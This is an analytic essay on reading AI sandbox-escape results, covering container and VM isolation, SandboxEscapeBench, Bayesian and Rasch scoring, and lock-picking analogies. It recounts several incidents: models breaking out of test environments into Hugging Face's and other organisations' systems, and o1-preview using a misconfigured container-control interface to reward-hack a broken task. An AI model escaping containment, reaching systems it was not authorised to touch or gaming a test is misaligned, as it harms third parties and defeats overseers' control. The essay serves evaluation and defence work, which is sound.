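# Judging the test environment in AI containment experiments: when an escape shows skill and when it shows a weak setup

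## What a containment test is and how its setup can go wrong

A containment test is a test of an AI model whose result depends on whether the model stays inside a restricted computing environment, called a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. The idea predates its use on AI. The entry's earliest definition dates from 2000 and gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page loads into a visitor's browser.

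Sandboxes matter for AI because current models work as agents. An agent writes commands, runs them, reads the output and decides what to run next. Nobody can predict the whole sequence beforehand. Since 2024, several developers have reported models that escaped a test environment or turned out never to have been contained. Escaping a sandbox that almost any program could have left is poor evidence of skill, so a reader needs to know the setup quality, meaning how hard the sandbox is to leave and how well that difficulty is known.

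### Containers, virtual machines and closed networks

Evaluators build sandboxes from a few standard parts, often one inside another. The lightest is the container, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and gives it a private view of the operating system that hides the machine's other programs. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that all containers on a host machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. This sharing is dangerous because, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation of a system for running AI tests, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

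A virtual machine has its own kernel. One definition in NIST's *Virtual Machine (VM)* is a complete stack of virtual hardware, guest operating system and applications. A program that takes control of the guest's kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine among its guests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not consider ordinary containers a strong boundary on their own and recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) cite that guidance as agreeing with their own results in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*.

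Separate network rules determine what the sandbox may contact. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects its host but leaves other systems on the internet exposed. In METR's system, a sandbox therefore has no internet access unless whoever sets up the test enables it. The strictest arrangement is an air gap, a physical separation from outside networks, but complete isolation is often impractical because many tasks require the model to install software. OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face describes one compromise, in which an internal service supplied software packages so that the sandboxes did not need to contact public services. Such a service is part of the containment boundary, even if testers don't recognize it as such.

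The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes the design the institute uses for its own tests. The testing software runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it. An escape then means that those commands reach a file, machine or network they should not reach, even if the model itself is not copied or moved.

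Evaluators use sandboxes primarily to prevent damage. In 2025, UK AISI said its main concern was accidental harm to infrastructure, and that deliberate attacks by misaligned models were something to prepare for. Sandboxes matter more in cybersecurity tests because developers commonly conduct them as safeguards-off runs, reducing refusals or filters to see the model's full capability. For example, OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face incident without the classifiers that restrict dangerous cyber activity in its products.

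### Three kinds of containment test

In the most direct kind of containment test, the evaluator tells the model to escape. SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 test tasks that Marchand and colleagues built, works this way. The model can run commands inside a container and is told that it is in one and should get out, but not which weakness the designers planted. The tasks follow the format of capture-the-flag (CTF) security exercises, in which a player has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Here the flag is outside the container. The designers put the container inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape does no harm. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) calls this a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox".

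Other escapes happen while a model is working on a different task. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws when the models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls this a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the assigned tasks. The sandbox was there to support that test and had no planted weakness or reference solution, so anyone who wants to know how hard it was to escape has to work that out afterwards.

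In other cases, everyone thought a model was confined when it was not. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September the count had risen to four incidents. According to Anthropic's later assessment, Claude had information that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Reaching the internet was therefore no evidence of skill, whatever skill the models showed against the organisations' systems. A separate UK AISI incident fits none of the three kinds because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

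The distinction matters because evaluators want to learn about both capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. Ordering a model to escape is meant to remove the effect of propensity, but it does so imperfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks in its first response, and Marchand and colleagues found that it stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures. Some of those failures may reflect unwillingness. When a model escapes without orders, the escape reflects both capability and propensity. If there was no barrier, evaluators can study only the model's conduct.

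### Containment as a research subject

Early writing on containment concerned machines that did not yet exist, and much of it was pessimistic. The writer Vernor Vinge argued that confinement is impractical in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in conversations with people acting as its gatekeepers, and persuaded some of them to let it out even though they had money at stake. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". It also reproduces an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable because no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. This proof does not settle whether an evaluator's particular sandbox can contain a particular model.

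*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) moved the subject towards engineering. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Containment was meant to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and to keep observations of it trustworthy during a test. To do both, a container should block unintended channels, protect the logs, allow exact reruns, return the hardware to a clean state and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. One of the paper's thought experiments roughly resembles the OpenAI incident. A program learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score, finds bugs in the game, uses them to reach the software around the game, and ends up running code on the host, although nobody asked it to escape.

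The early full statement came a year later. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, present containment as a tool for testing and developing AI safely, and deny that it is a long-term solution. They divide the problem into seven parts:

- threat modelling
- the trade-off between security and usability
- concrete mechanisms
- the management of sensitive information
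- human factors
- tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down at signs of trouble
- graceful degradation, which means staying secure when a component fails

The 2017 paper also sorts containment by how much of a burden it places on researchers. Heavy containment, intended for a superintelligent system, might let out only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as specialised hardware or independent supervision in real time. Light containment uses measures simple enough for anyone to adopt, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Most of the containment in present-day tests is light by this scale, and the paper did not expect light measures to hold a superintelligent system.

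Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, so they wanted to layer several dissimilar mechanisms. They also point out that an air gap does not protect the integrity of the test, so a disconnected machine can still return a wrong score.

The literature has since grown, but it is fragmented. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories and finds that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark. As a result, there is no common scale for rating a given sandbox. Rashidi adds that the enforcement mechanisms in these papers all assume that whoever writes the access rules is honest, and that they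 don't address mistakes in writing the rules. The misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents was a closely related human error.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A sandbox in a test is a measuring instrument, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions for trusting one. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the model has the target capability. Outcome validity holds when the success signal truly indicates success. Together they make a chain of equivalences:

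model has the skill ⇔ model completes the task ⇔ test records a success

Both links fail in well-known benchmarks, which is why Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for designers. In a test of airline customer service, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were impossible by design and empty responses were scored as correct refusals. A widely used programming test counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of checks, but the checks can miss important cases.

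In a sound escape test, a model without the skill cannot get out, and nothing except lack of skill keeps a model in. Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for each task to show that it was solvable, and read the records of successful escapes to check whether the model had used the planted weakness. Evaluators also need a reliable way to tell whether a model has escaped. Some hardened sandboxes imitate a kernel, and from inside they can look less secure than an ordinary container because the imitation displays controls that do nothing. METR therefore advises evaluators to score a breakout by whether the model reached the host.

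### Six faults in a setup

A model can escape through three kinds of weakness. A misconfiguration is a setting that the environment's builders got wrong. A known flaw is a published weakness in the software itself, usually with a fix available. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that the software's maker did not know about when someone exploited it. These weaknesses are not always faults in the test. SandboxEscapeBench, for example, includes misconfigurations and known flaws on purpose, each with a difficulty rating. But a misconfiguration spoils the measurement if nobody knew it was there.

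The table lists six ways a setup can fail as an instrument. All the examples are fictional.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | A technician forgets to switch off a test machine's internet access. | An open door passes for a breakout. |
| Overlooked service | A print server accepts jobs from the sandbox and also has a connection to the office network. | The boundary is weaker than the plan of it. |
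| Broken task | The task requires a file from a server that never started. | A skilled model fails, or goes looking elsewhere. |
| Unintended route | The designers hide the flag behind a difficult flaw and leave a copy in an open folder. | The score credits a skill that the model did not use. |
| Crash | The sandbox freezes halfway through a correct solution. | A skilled model gets a zero. |
| False statement to the model | The instructions describe a replica, but the target is a real company's server. | The model's conduct is hard to interpret. |

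An unintended route is a way to succeed that the designers did not plan or notice. Even careful designers leave such routes. Models found four during the development of SandboxEscapeBench, and Marchand and colleagues then closed them. These designers were specialists building a test of escape, so they had good reason to look for gaps. A sandbox that only houses some other test will probably get less scrutiny.

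Zhu and colleagues treat an impossible task as a source of false failures, and in most tests that is the only harm it does. In a sandbox, it can also give a persistent model a reason to look outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes a training run in May 2026 in which it accidentally set an impossible task. The agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and tried to get online through the internal package service, but failed.

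Crashes can cause the opposite error, making models look less skilled than they are. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models much longer runs, they found that the sandbox had stopped responding in 47% to 100% of failures, depending on the model, usually because the model had broken it while trying to escape. They count these runs as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. That rule is sensible for estimating risk in deployment, but it underestimates what the models could do.

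A test setup can also be flawed even if no agent has exploited it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines a collection of agent tasks called AutoLab and finds that several agents solved tasks honestly even though a shortcut to the score was open, which the next model may take. In 19 of the 24 tasks with such shortcuts, the cause was hidden state, such as material left within the agent's reach, or a failure in the evaluation pipeline. The paper calls for a new audit whenever anyone changes the task files, the scoring rule or the software that runs the test.

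## The lock-picking comparison: what an escape says about skill

We learn little about someone's skill from hearing that they opened a lock unless we know which lock it was. According to the lock-security website Security Laboratories, the lock researcher Marc Tobias and several others opened Kryptonite bicycle locks with a ballpoint pen in 2004. Once the trick was public, anyone with a pen could try it. By contrast, Joseph Bramah's London firm put a lock in its shop window in 1790 and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Nobody won the money until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened the lock after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. He received the prize only after an argument about the conditions of the attempt.

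The comparison became common in AI debates in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten likened OpenAI's test to locking an expert lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and being surprised when he picks the one on the exit door. OpenAI had connected the sandbox to an internal software service, so in a later version from the same thread, the lockpicker is allowed to visit a hardware shop in the same building and leaves through its back door.

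*AI Sandbox Escape Spectacle*, a blog post from August 2026, uses the lock-picking comparison to sort the year's incidents. In its account, OpenAI's models picked a lock, while other companies' models walked through unlocked doors. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, makes a similar division for school technology offices and adds two kinds of story that fit the comparison less well. In one, the agent stays inside its sandbox but writes a file that a trusted program outside later runs. In the other, researchers weaken the sandbox on purpose.

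The security researcher Thomas Ptacek put the most blame on the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he believed a freely downloadable model from 2025, given suitable hacking tools, could manage this kind of escape in most networks. In his view, the escape is surprising only to people who assume OpenAI's sandboxes are more secure. Running such a weaker model in the same environment would test his claim.

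### Ratings for locks and lockpickers

People who make and test locks measure difficulty mainly in time. UL 437, a standard from the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets the minimum time a lock must resist each kind of attack. For picking, Lockwiki's *UL 437* lists 10 minutes for door locks, 30 minutes for the key locks on safes and similar containers, and 45 minutes for locks that need two keys. Testers may use both ordinary picks and picks made for that particular lock. The active edition, ULSE's *Key Locks* (2013), also covers cabinet locks.

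Ratings for the combination locks on safes also specify who is attacking. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) describes the American classes, which rate how well a lock resists manipulation, or working out the combination from small cues in the dial. A Group 1 lock should resist an expert for at least 20 hours, and a Group 2M lock for up to two. An ordinary Group 2 lock only has to resist people without expertise. Blaze found that the safe trade defined its adversaries far more precisely than computer security did. That still seems to be true, judging by the lack of a shared benchmark in Rashidi's survey.

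These ratings have limits, each with a counterpart in sandboxes. Blaze points out that a rating is not a true lower bound on the time an attacker needs, because a better tool may appear after the test. It is also not much use as an upper bound, because laboratory conditions favour the attacker. A government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or more to open in the field.

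A rating also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Lockwiki's list of timed attacks for UL 437 includes picking, impressioning (making a working key from the marks that a lock leaves on a blank one) and various kinds of force, but not bypassing, which means getting round the locking mechanism instead of working it. A US Navy requirement for the doors of ammunition stores, published by the facilities command NAVFAC, does include bypassing among the methods that a lock must resist for 15 minutes. An article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that tests for compliance with another American standard often leave out certain bypass methods. In WIRED's *Gross insecurity of high tech locks exposed*, the lock maker Kwikset tells researchers that its locks had passed the most stringent lock-picking standard. Tobias replies that some tools and techniques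 can open such certified locks in 30 seconds or less.

An unintended route out of a sandbox is a bypass in this sense. Even if the designers rated the difficulty of the planned route correctly, the rating will be wrong for a model that takes another route. A sandbox is only as hard to leave as its easiest exit, and physical security is limited in the same way. Blaze found that formidable safes often had Group 2 locks, which anyone who knew the procedure could open by manipulation without leaving evidence. According to BHMA (2010), a cabinet lock standard from the American hardware makers' association, a burglar may evade a lock "by entry elsewhere on the property".

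Hobbyists also rank the pickers. Lockwiki's *Belt ranking* describes a scheme run by LockPickers United, with coloured belts borrowed from the martial arts. A white belt requires opening a lock of any kind with any tool. For a yellow belt, the qualifying locks include a common Master padlock. The black belt list has locks such as the Abloy Protec, and candidates must also show advanced skills or complete a special project. Members send in documentation, which moderators review. The colours are also used to rate locks, so calling one "a blue-belt lock" conveys its difficulty to people who have never seen it.

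This works because many people have tried the same locks. An evaluator who reports an escape has often tested only one model, in a sandbox that nobody else has tried.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns the comparison into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. For an escape, the rule is:

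posterior odds = prior odds × P(escape | skilled) / P(escape | unskilled)

The prior odds are the odds that the model is skilled before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(escape | skilled) is the probability that a skilled model would escape this sandbox, and P(escape | unskilled) is the same probability for an unskilled model. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. "Skilled" can mean whatever the evaluator wants to detect, such as the ability to find and exploit a software flaw without help, as long as the evaluator defines it before looking at the result.

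Suppose an observer thinks a model is 50% likely to be skilled. The sandbox is weak, so a skilled model would escape 99% of the time and an unskilled one 90% of the time. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) If the model escapes, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The odds that the model is skilled rise from 1:1 to 1.1:1, which is a probability of 52%, so the observer learns almost nothing about its skill from the escape.

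A strong sandbox might be one that a skilled model escapes 30% of the time and an unskilled model 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.30/0.01, or 30, so an escape raises the observer's probability that the model is skilled from 50% to 97%. A skilled model escapes this sandbox far less often than the weak one, but an escape is better evidence of skill because an unskilled model so rarely manages it.

A different prior changes the final probability but not the ratio. An observer who gave the model only a 10% chance of being skilled would raise that to 11% after an escape from the weak sandbox and to 77% after an escape from the strong one. Repeating the test does not easily make up for a weak sandbox. Ratios from independent tests multiply, but the model would have to escape from 36 separate weak sandboxes to reach a combined ratio of 30.

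Ptacek's remark is a claim about the formula's denominator. If a model from 2025 would have escaped about as often as OpenAI's models of 2026, the ratio is close to 1 and the escape is weak evidence of how far models have advanced. How clever the escape looks in the transcript matters to this argument only to the extent that a weaker model would have missed the route.

### When nobody knows how strong the sandbox was

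Observers of a real incident seldom know whether the sandbox was weak or strong. Suppose the two are equally likely. A skilled model then escapes with probability 0.645, the average of 0.99 and 0.30, and an unskilled model escapes with probability 0.455, the average of 0.90 and 0.01. The ratio is 1.42, so an escape raises the probability that the model is skilled from 50% to 59%.

One might have expected the answer to lie halfway between 52% and 97%, at about 75%. It is much lower because the escape is also evidence about the sandbox. Averaged over skilled and unskilled models, the weak sandbox lets a model out 94.5% of the time and the strong one 15.5% of the time. An escape therefore raises the probability that the sandbox was weak from 50% to 86%:

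0.945 / (0.945 + 0.155) = 0.86

So the same event changes belief about the model by 9 percentage points and belief about the sandbox by 36. An observer who knows only that an escape was reported should suspect that the setup was weak.

Repeating the test in the same sandbox does not strengthen the case for skill and can slightly weaken it. Suppose the model escapes a second time, and the two runs are independent apart from sharing the model and the sandbox. The probability that the sandbox was weak rises to 95%, and the probability that the model is skilled falls from 59% to 57%. A skilled model would escape the strong sandbox twice in a row only 9% of the time, so two escapes in two runs suggest a weak sandbox more than they suggest skill.

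A baseline does help. Evaluators can run a model known to be unskilled in an exact copy of the sandbox. Hobbs's critics could not run the equivalent test, which would have required an ordinary locksmith and another 60 years. If the unskilled model also escapes, the observer's confidence that the first model is skilled drops back to 52%, and if it fails, that confidence rises to 80%. Inspecting the settings directly would be better still, provided that it settles whether the sandbox was weak or strong, because confidence would then be 52% for a weak sandbox or 97% for a strong one.

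### What a failure to escape shows

When a model stays inside, the same formula applies, using the probabilities of failure instead of escape. In the weak sandbox, a skilled model fails 1% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.1, and belief in the model's skill falls from 50% to 9%. In the strong sandbox, a skilled model fails 70% of the time and an unskilled one 99% of the time. Belief falls only to 41%, because most skilled models fail there too.

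Some tasks are so broken that no model could succeed, whatever its skill. Both probabilities of failure are then 100%, so their ratio is 1 and the observer's estimate stays at 50%.

| Setup | Skilled model escapes | Unskilled model escapes | Belief in skill after an escape | Belief in skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sandbox | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Strong sandbox | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
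| Equally likely to be either | 64.5% | 45.5% | 59% | 39% |
| Broken task | 0% | 0% | cannot occur | 50% |

Failing to escape a weak sandbox is good evidence that a model lacks skill, even though escaping one is poor evidence that it has skill. Similarly, a driving examiner learns more from a candidate who cannot start the car than from one who can.

That holds only if the model was trying. Suppose that any model, skilled or not, declines to try half the time. A failure in the weak sandbox then lowers the belief that the model is skilled from 50% to 48%, instead of to 9%, so it is almost no evidence of a lack of skill. The refusals that Marchand and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.2 therefore affect how its score should be read, and evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous skill have to show that the model tried.

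### Placing models and sandboxes on one scale

The division into skilled and unskilled models, and into weak and strong sandboxes, is crude. Psychologists who design examinations have a finer tool, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. The Rasch model gives each test-taker an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability of success depends only on the gap between them:

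P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. The LockPickers United belt system roughly follows the same idea, using one set of colours to rank both people and locks.

The Rasch model also measures how much a single attempt adds to an estimate of ability. Statisticians call this quantity the information, and it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success.

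| θ − b | Probability of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

A task gives the most information about ability when success and failure are equally likely. When ability is four units above or below the task's difficulty, the task gives about one-fourteenth as much. An evaluator who needs 16 well-matched tasks to reach a given precision would therefore need about 226 tasks that are four units too easy or too hard.

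The Rasch model also explains why escapes are informative in strong sandboxes and failures in weak ones. Take two models whose abilities lie three units apart. In a sandbox four units below the weaker model's ability, both nearly always get out. The likelihood ratio, stronger model over weaker, is 1.02 for an escape but 0.05 for a failure, which is strong evidence for the weaker model. In a sandbox four units above the weaker model's ability, the ratio is 15 for an escape and 0.74 for a failure. Halfway between the two abilities, the ratios are 4.5 and 0.22, so the evaluator learns a fair amount either way. An evaluator who does not know a model's ability in advance should therefore use sandboxes of several difficulties, as SandboxEscapeBench does with its graded tasks. An accidental escape gives a result at only one difficulty, which nobody chose.

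The assumption that a single number can describe ability is doubtful when the tasks are escapes. A model may be good at spotting misconfigurations and poor at attacking a kernel, in which case its rank depends on the mix of tasks. The designers' estimate of b, the task's difficulty, may also be wrong. A forgotten network connection can turn one of the hardest tasks into one of the easiest, and an evaluator who keeps the old value of b will credit the model with far more ability than it needed. Estimating b from the results of many different models guards against this, because a supposedly hard task that weak models keep solving stands out.

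### Any lock yields to enough effort

The Astral Codex Ten commenter who introduced the lock-picking comparison drew a lesson from it that seems to undermine all this grading. The commenter argued that because "any lock can be picked with sufficient effort", switching to another brand of lock won't stop an expert. To contain an expert, the commenter recommended adding a guard, meaning live monitoring by competent people who can stop the run, or cutting the network connection.

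This is sensible security advice, but as an objection to measuring skill by difficulty, it leaves out the fact that lock ratings measure effort. A 10-minute lock and a 20-hour lock may both be opened eventually, but a person who opens the second in an afternoon has still done something most people cannot.

The objection does show that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the strong sandbox, a skilled model succeeds on 30% of attempts and an unskilled one on 1%. If each makes 10 independent attempts, the skilled model escapes at least once 97% of the time and the unskilled one 10% of the time, so an escape raises the observer's probability that the model is skilled from 50% to 91%. With 100 attempts, the chances of escape are almost 100% and 63%, and the observer's probability rises only to 61%. At least one escape in 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence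 of skill, although an escape on a single attempt would be near-proof. Security Laboratories makes a related point about locks, that an exploit is a problem when it is reliable and repeatable, and that the mere existence of one does not make a lock insecure. A model's success rate per attempt is likewise much more informative than the fact that it once escaped.

### Software could in principle be flawless

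Another contributor to the Astral Codex Ten thread rejected the comparison, arguing that software doesn't have to be vulnerable in the way a mechanical lock does. A lock's moving parts must have small gaps between them, and a picker can always exploit those gaps. Apart from attacks that use stolen or guessed passwords, an attack on software uses a path through the code that should have been closed, and programmers could close every such path with enough work. By this argument, a perfect sandbox is possible, but people keep failing to build one because it is extremely hard.

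The argument is right about what is possible, but the likelihood ratio depends on the sandbox the evaluator used. Babcock and colleagues found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major product they examined. More recently, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines often enough to persuade the tester that an off-the-shelf one cannot contain a capable agent. Even harmless-looking features, such as a display, gave the model more to attack. A sandbox with flawless code would also still enforce any mistakes in its configuration.

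A perfect sandbox would also be useless for measuring skill. Every model would fail to escape, so we would learn no more than we would from a broken task. To measure skill, some models must be able to get out while others can't, even though good containment means that none get out. SandboxEscapeBench meets both needs by nesting one sandbox inside another, using the inner one to test skill and the outer one to contain any model that escapes.

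A software sandbox can become much easier to escape within a day. While a flaw is unknown, a model has to discover it. Once someone publishes it with working instructions, a much less able model can follow them, until the evaluator installs a fix that closes that route. The same thing happens with locks, as the ballpoint pen showed, but more slowly. A difficulty rating for a sandbox should therefore include a date and list the fixes the evaluator had installed by then.

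### Easy escapes and exposed systems

The most important practical objection is that even if the arithmetic is right, skill isn't what matters. Real systems are badly configured too. A model that can escape a carelessly built sandbox can presumably break into a company with carelessly built systems, and the intrusion could do just as much harm if it took little skill.

There is good evidence for the premise. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models got into real organisations through weak passwords and services that did not check who was using them. They did not need to exploit a sophisticated flaw. Leading AI companies make security mistakes too. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that OpenAI noticed trouble on an internal server and rebuilt the machine without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for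 weeks. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten found it truly frightening that so few software companies treat security as more than an annoyance.

Skill is a property of the model and is separate from exposure, which is the chance that a model with a given skill gets into the systems people actually run. Exposure therefore also depends on the state of those systems. Suppose that 80% of real systems are as weak as the weak sandbox and the rest are as strong as the strong one. A skilled model would get into a randomly chosen system 85% of the time and an unskilled one 72% of the time. Both figures are alarming and they are close together, so an observer would have good reason to worry about a model even without knowing whether it is skilled.

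An attacker that does not care which organisation it enters is more likely to succeed when it has many targets, because it needs only one with weak security. Even against strong systems, an unskilled model with a 1% chance at each has a 63% chance of getting into at least one of a hundred, if the chances are independent.

It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to take an easy escape as a sign of extraordinary ability or to dismiss it because the sandbox was weak. A weak sandbox doesn't make the model harmless. Still, an easy escape is evidence about exposure only to the extent that real systems share the sandbox's weakness. A fault peculiar to one evaluator's test equipment bears mainly on that evaluator. Miner's advice to schools concerns a fault they could share, which is that a network may allow more than somebody said it did. He tells them to check the actual settings before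 they trust a vendor's assurance that a tool has no internet access.

Easy exits are also useful for studying propensity. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Getting out takes comparatively little skill, so the result depends more on whether the model chooses to do it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A description doesn't make a sandbox harder to leave, so if it keeps models inside, it must do so by changing their behavior.

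## OpenAI's o1 in 2024: a broken task and an exposed control interface

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering. The same day, it published a system card, a report on the models' safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). About a page of it describes one attempt at a hacking exercise, in which o1-preview got the flag even though the machine it was supposed to attack had never started. People soon began calling this a breakout, and researchers still cite it.

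### One attempt among many

OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were good enough at attacking software to pose a serious risk. It gave them more than a hundred capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from hacking competitions at high-school, college and professional level. A model had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI chose only challenges with a working environment. For the two harder levels, an in-house expert also checked that each challenge needed at least two attack steps and that copying a textbook example would not solve it.

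In the attempt that became known, o1-preview had to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container, but a bug in OpenAI's test system kept that container from starting. When the model could not connect, it treated this as a network fault and searched the challenge network for its target. Instead it found a control interface that administrators use to start, stop and inspect containers on the virtual machine hosting the test. A misconfiguration had left the interface reachable. The model briefly investigated why the target had not started but could not repair it, so it used the interface to start another copy and obtained the flag.

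This was a "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, which OpenAI used only for research and had not put through the safety training that the released model received.

OpenAI classified the event as reward hacking, which means reaching the measured goal in an easier way than the designers intended. It considered the model's behavior benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the event. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will take similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, because those steps help with almost any goal. In this case, the resource was access to the host, which the model used to get the flag.

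### Two faults with different effects

The failed target and the exposed interface were separate faults, and what a captured flag would have meant depends on which of them were present.

| | Interface closed | Interface exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Target running** | A flag is evidence of the intended skill. | A flag may have come by either route, so someone has to read the transcript. |
| **Target not running** | No model can get the flag. | A flag is evidence only that the model used the interface. |

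OpenAI's test was in the bottom right cell. The target never ran, so the attempt could not show whether o1-preview could exploit the flaw the challenge was about. If the interface had been closed, OpenAI would have recorded an ordinary failure that showed just as little about that skill, and probably nobody would have written about it.

The misconfiguration made a different kind of success possible, but it might have gone unnoticed if the target had worked, because a model with a working target has little reason to search the network. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the interface was also reachable during other challenges. If it was, and the models left it alone whenever their target was running, the broken task probably prompted o1-preview to search. The impossible spreadsheet task of May 2026 had a similar effect, although that agent did not escape.

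OpenAI's rule about working environments did not prevent the first fault. Either the target worked when OpenAI selected the challenge and failed later, or the check missed the problem. To rely on such a rule, a designer has to test the target at the start of every attempt.

OpenAI stated that the security of its infrastructure does not rely on the isolation between container and host or on the boundary of the virtual machine, and that the system remained secure despite the misconfiguration. Some other barrier, which OpenAI did not name, must therefore have separated the test from everything else. Nothing in the account suggests that the model reached that barrier.

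That is a reasonable answer to concerns about damage, but it is a less adequate answer to concerns about the measurement. The score depended on the inner boundaries because a flag is evidence of hacking skill only if getting it requires attacking the target. OpenAI also marked a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded, so a single odd run could change the result. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether this flag counted.

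### How the event became a breakout

The breakout wording came from the OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer, who posted on the day of the release that his favourite moment in the system card was when the model realised its target was down and "broke out of its host VM" to restart it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* included the post and compared the model to Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who beat an unwinnable exam by cheating. That exam was unwinnable by design, unlike o1's task, which was broken by accident. ZME Science wrote of an unexpected ability to "break out of its virtual machine environment" and also quoted OpenAI's statement about its barriers.

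This wording gets the direction wrong. The interface was on the host virtual machine, so the model gained control over containers inside that machine. To break out of the virtual machine, the model would have had to get past the hypervisor, and OpenAI describes no such step. The word "escape" is still defensible in a looser sense, because an opening left by mistake let the model's commands reach a part of the host that the designers had not meant them to reach.

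Other accounts omit one of the two faults or describe them unclearly. The Decoder put the event under a heading about o1 trying to trick the evaluation system, and wrote that the model started a modified copy of the target "instead of following the intended path", but the target was down, so there was no intended path to follow. Marchand and colleagues, who cite the event as a reason for building SandboxEscapeBench, mention the misconfiguration but not the failed target. In their summary, the model finds the interface and uses it to read protected files, so readers would not learn that it had an innocent reason to start searching.

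*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account but errs in the other direction. It mentions the failed target but places the interface on "the real network outside any sandbox", whereas OpenAI described a challenge network. It concludes that the model had essentially escaped its testing environment, then adds that the testing apparently took place on an isolated network. It also says the model was untroubled by breaking the competition's guidelines, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any guideline that the model broke.

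### Good evidence of persistence, poor evidence of escape skill

The likelihood ratio for this flag depends on which trait of o1-preview one asks about.

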